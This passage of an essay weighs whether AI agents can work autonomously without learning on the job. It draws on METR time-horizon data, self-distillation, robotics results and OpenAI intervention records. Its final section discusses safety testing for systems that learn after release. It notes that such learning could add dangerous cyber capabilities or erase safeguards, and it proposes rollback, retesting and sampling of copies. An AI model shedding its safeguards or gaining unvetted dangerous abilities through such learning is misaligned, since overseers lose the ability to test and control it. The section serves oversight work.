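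For unusual work, supporters of broad training rely on in-context learning. If an employee needs six months to become productive, perhaps a model could keep six months of experience in its input. At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, six months of work (1,000 hours) contain 2 million words, or about 2.6 million tokens. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* reports that several models accept 1 to 2 million tokens, so the words nearly fit. A video recording would not fit, because Patel puts an hour of video at about a million tokens, or a billion for the whole period.

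Memory is another constraint. According to Patel, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters stores 320 kilobytes of working data for every token in its input. For 2.6 million tokens, that is about 830 gigabytes, or six times the size of the model, and each employee's record would need separate working data. Newer designs can compress this data, but a model may still use a long record badly. Patel cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that performance can fall when a model receives much longer inputs than it trained on.

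Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer, expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from how people learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that models would be transformational even if they never learned on the job, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. He may well be right, but the job is still not autonomous if a firm reorganises it so that a person handles the six difficult invoices.

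### What long software tasks show

The best evidence for broad training comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it pays skilled people to complete tasks, records how long they take, and runs each AI agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve that we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run.

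In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. With h = 16 hours and k = 1, the formula gives 80% success on four-hour tasks, which matches the 80% horizon usually quoted for that model. The same curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure 99% reliability.

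*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In an update, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The original paper attributes much of the growth to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. This supports the case for broad training, because adapting to a mistake during a task is a form of learning within a session. GPT-6 Astra also learned within a session when it worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3.

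The trend is more certain than the horizon of any particular model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

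The choice of tasks matters more than these errors for judging autonomy. Most tasks are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and developers train models heavily on this kind of work. The people METR times are new to the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. They resemble the outsider who has the building firm's documents, so even a very long time horizon can't show whether a model would handle the six invoices that depend on earlier months. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents and that mistakes rarely have consequences.

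METR has since tried to cover more of what real work involves. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Learning from experience might improve this judgement, but the tests didn't examine whether it does.

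Records from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. An expert on a project may finish in 10 minutes what takes METR's outsiders 100, which explains part of the difference. After accounting for that, the benchmark horizons are still three or four times as long. The agents' lack of knowledge about the company may explain some of the remaining difference, but so may the messiness of real requests.

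### The case for learning on the job

In an earlier essay, *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, Patel argues that workers use judgement and context a hundred times a day, in ways that vary by person and by day. He concludes that no predefined set of skills is enough to automate even a single job. His 2026 essay adds that a model's most useful training data appears only after release, when it becomes clear what an organisation wants from the model and which mistakes it makes there.

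Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation. The agent should therefore keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in, as it moves or things change.

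Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. Real work always produces cases that the training data didn't contain, and it changes over time, so they argue that more training data alone can't solve the problem. Currently, when a model fails, human experts have to notice the failure, collect new data and rebuild the model. Dupoux and colleagues write that a released model learns "essentially *nothing*". This is true of its weights, but the model does learn in context.

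Javed accepts that context can change what a model does, but thinks the weights must change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but some learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. Notes would hardly be enough to teach that, but they would be enough to handle the supplier that bills twice, so his example doesn't show that every lesson at work needs new weights. Learning to recognise a subcontractor in trouble is probably somewhere in between.

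Some products already update their models' weights from use. Cursor, a code editor, retrains its autocomplete model on over 400 million requests a day, according to Patel. All its users help train the model on the same task, predicting which edits people accept. The building firm produces only 72 unusual invoices a year, and a model couldn't learn the same things from anyone else's invoices.

Patel describes on-policy self-distillation, which might work with less data. After a week's work, the model with the full record in its input acts as the teacher, and a copy without the record acts as the student. Suppose the student gives a 20% probability to holding a suspicious invoice and the teacher gives 90%. Training on the student's own attempts moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, so the student learns the lesson without memorising the record. The method doesn't need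 a separate mark for each decision. But the student can learn only what the teacher infers from the record, so if the teacher infers the wrong lesson, the student will learn that too.

### Computer use and robots

Patel also claims that models struggle to improve at tasks they can't replay. For a programming task, a developer can start a thousand agents from copies of the same files and reinforce whatever works. But a thousand agents can't practise on the same online shop, because the shop will detect and block them. No one can replay a court case or an election to find out which decision determined the outcome. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though a computer can check the results of both.

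The evidence from computer use is inconclusive. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, compared with 72.4% for people. The benchmark runs on resettable virtual computers, so models can replay tasks of this kind, which weakens the result as a counterexample. Patel expects rapid progress once models can build accurate copies of common websites and programs for practice. He also mentions other possible causes of the delay in computer use, including a shortage of good visual training data. To separate these causes, a tester could compare a model's performance on a fixed copy of an online shop with its performance on a live shop that changes its layout every week. Both are equally visual, but only the copy allows exact replays.

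METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurements to computer use and self-driving, with less detailed data. It found similar exponential trends outside software, though at very different levels. Simulators may have contributed to this progress. When Sutton and Javed's interviewer mentioned that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers must repeatedly find and correct places where the simulation differs from real roads. If so, these systems still depend on people to supply what the simulation lacks.

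Robots are a harder test, because every real attempt takes time and can break something. Patel points out that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, so the hardware can do useful work. He says models still can't perform complex, open-ended tasks after millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. He cites no measurements, and the person controlling the robot already has a lifetime of physical experience.

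Robots can learn narrow skills from much less. In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, and it succeeded 80% to 90% of the time at tasks such as inserting a battery. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics On-Device model could adapt to new tasks after 50 to 100 demonstrations. Later that year, the company Physical Intelligence let robots practise real tasks such as making espresso, with people correcting some of their mistakes. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

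These results count against a strict version of Patel's claim, because the robots learned without thousands of identical attempts in a simulator. But fifty demonstrations are more than a few, and the robots repeated one job in similar surroundings. A better test of autonomous work would be to put a robot in an unfamiliar workshop, show it each new job once, and count its mistakes and the corrections it needs over the following week.

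### The case for automating research first

Weak learning might also be a temporary obstacle. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the leading companies plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers find ways to make models learn efficiently. AI research suits current models because much of it is programming, and many experiments run entirely inside a data centre, where a model can repeat them. Transformer reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

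METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic provides some support. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this figure from the public report. People remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants.

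So models can speed up research without being autonomous, which makes the plan easier to carry out. People can choose the directions and supply the lessons while models write code and run experiments. But the index combines benchmark scores, and its faster growth doesn't show that anyone is closer to a method that lets models learn on the job. Employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were 12 times as productive, while progress only about doubled. Either they overestimated the benefit, or other parts of the research are slowing progress.

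One of those parts may be judging what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write, and that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was good, and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced. This resembles the bookkeeper's problem with subcontractors, where cases are few and outcomes come late.

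An older test by METR compared how agents and human experts improve with time on seven machine-learning research tasks. Every agent did better than the experts when both had two hours, but with eight hours the experts overtook the best agent. The agents used models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison is still worth repeating with time limits of weeks, since a two-hour test alone would have favoured the agents and not shown the experts' faster improvement.

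### Why people intervened at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure covers the preceding six months and leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear. So researchers often steered their agents through longer work, but OpenAI doesn't report why.

When a researcher intervenes, poor learning is the likely cause only if the agent already had the relevant lesson and didn't use it. The researcher might instead have intervened because the request was unclear, an early result changed the goal, or the agent needed permission. The agent may also have made an error that it had no earlier chance to learn to avoid. Some interventions may have been unnecessary because the agent would have corrected itself.

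OpenAI could estimate how many interventions poor learning explains by sorting its records. Suppose that of 100 interventions, 35 supplied new information, 25 changed the goal, 20 gave permission and 20 corrected an error. Suppose also that 12 of the corrections were for errors somebody had corrected before. OpenAI could then rerun those 12 tasks with the earlier correction in the input. If the agent now avoids the error in nine of them, it had failed to retain or retrieve the lesson, and better memory would help. In the other three, it had the lesson and couldn't apply it. In this example, poor learning explains at most 12% of the interventions, though the share could be larger in work that depends more on experience.

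OpenAI's figure is evidence that its agents were not working autonomously on many longer tasks, but without such a breakdown it is only weak evidence that poor learning was the reason.

### Testing a system that learns after release

If developers do build systems that learn on the job, safety testing will become harder. Epoch AI points out that such a system could acquire dangerous capabilities after release. A company might correctly find before release that its model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. After three months of security work for customers, the same system might be able to, and the original test result would no longer apply.

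How much changes depends on how the company shares what its systems learn. Copies that learn separately for each customer will gradually diverge. If the company merges the lessons, as Patel expects could happen by the end of 2027, one update may give every copy an ability that only a few had developed. Learning can also remove safeguards. Transformer warns that if a model updated its weights after each piece of feedback, malicious users could teach it harmful behaviour and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports that Dupoux's group also acknowledges such risks.

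Before release, testers can measure both the system's starting level at a dangerous skill and how fast it improves with practice. They would run these tests in isolation, use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous tasks, and delete the practised copy afterwards. Suppose the system scores 20% at first, 26% after five practice sessions and 32% after ten, and the company considers 50% dangerous. At that rate, the system would reach 50% after another 15 sessions. But improvement may come in jumps, so the company should retest well before then.

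A faster method is to give the system the lessons it might eventually learn, such as an expert's guide or records of successful attempts. Epoch AI did this for its board game and also suggests trying more tools, different harnesses and groups of agents. If the guide takes the system past the danger level, the company should assume that experience could too, but a failure may only mean that the guide was poor.

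After release, a company can treat each change to the weights or to a shared memory as a new version. It would keep the previous version, rerun a fixed set of capability and safety tests, and undo the change if the system failed them. Testing updates in weekly batches would make this affordable, but the system would take longer to start using what it had learned.

Testing every copy is impractical when thousands of customers each have their own. If testers examine 300 randomly chosen copies and find no dangerous ability, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of copies have it, because if 1% did, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Among 100,000 copies, nearly 1,000 could still have the ability. Testers should also look for the copies most likely to have changed, such as those with the largest updates or the most practice in security work,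 and limit what any copy may do until it has passed testing.
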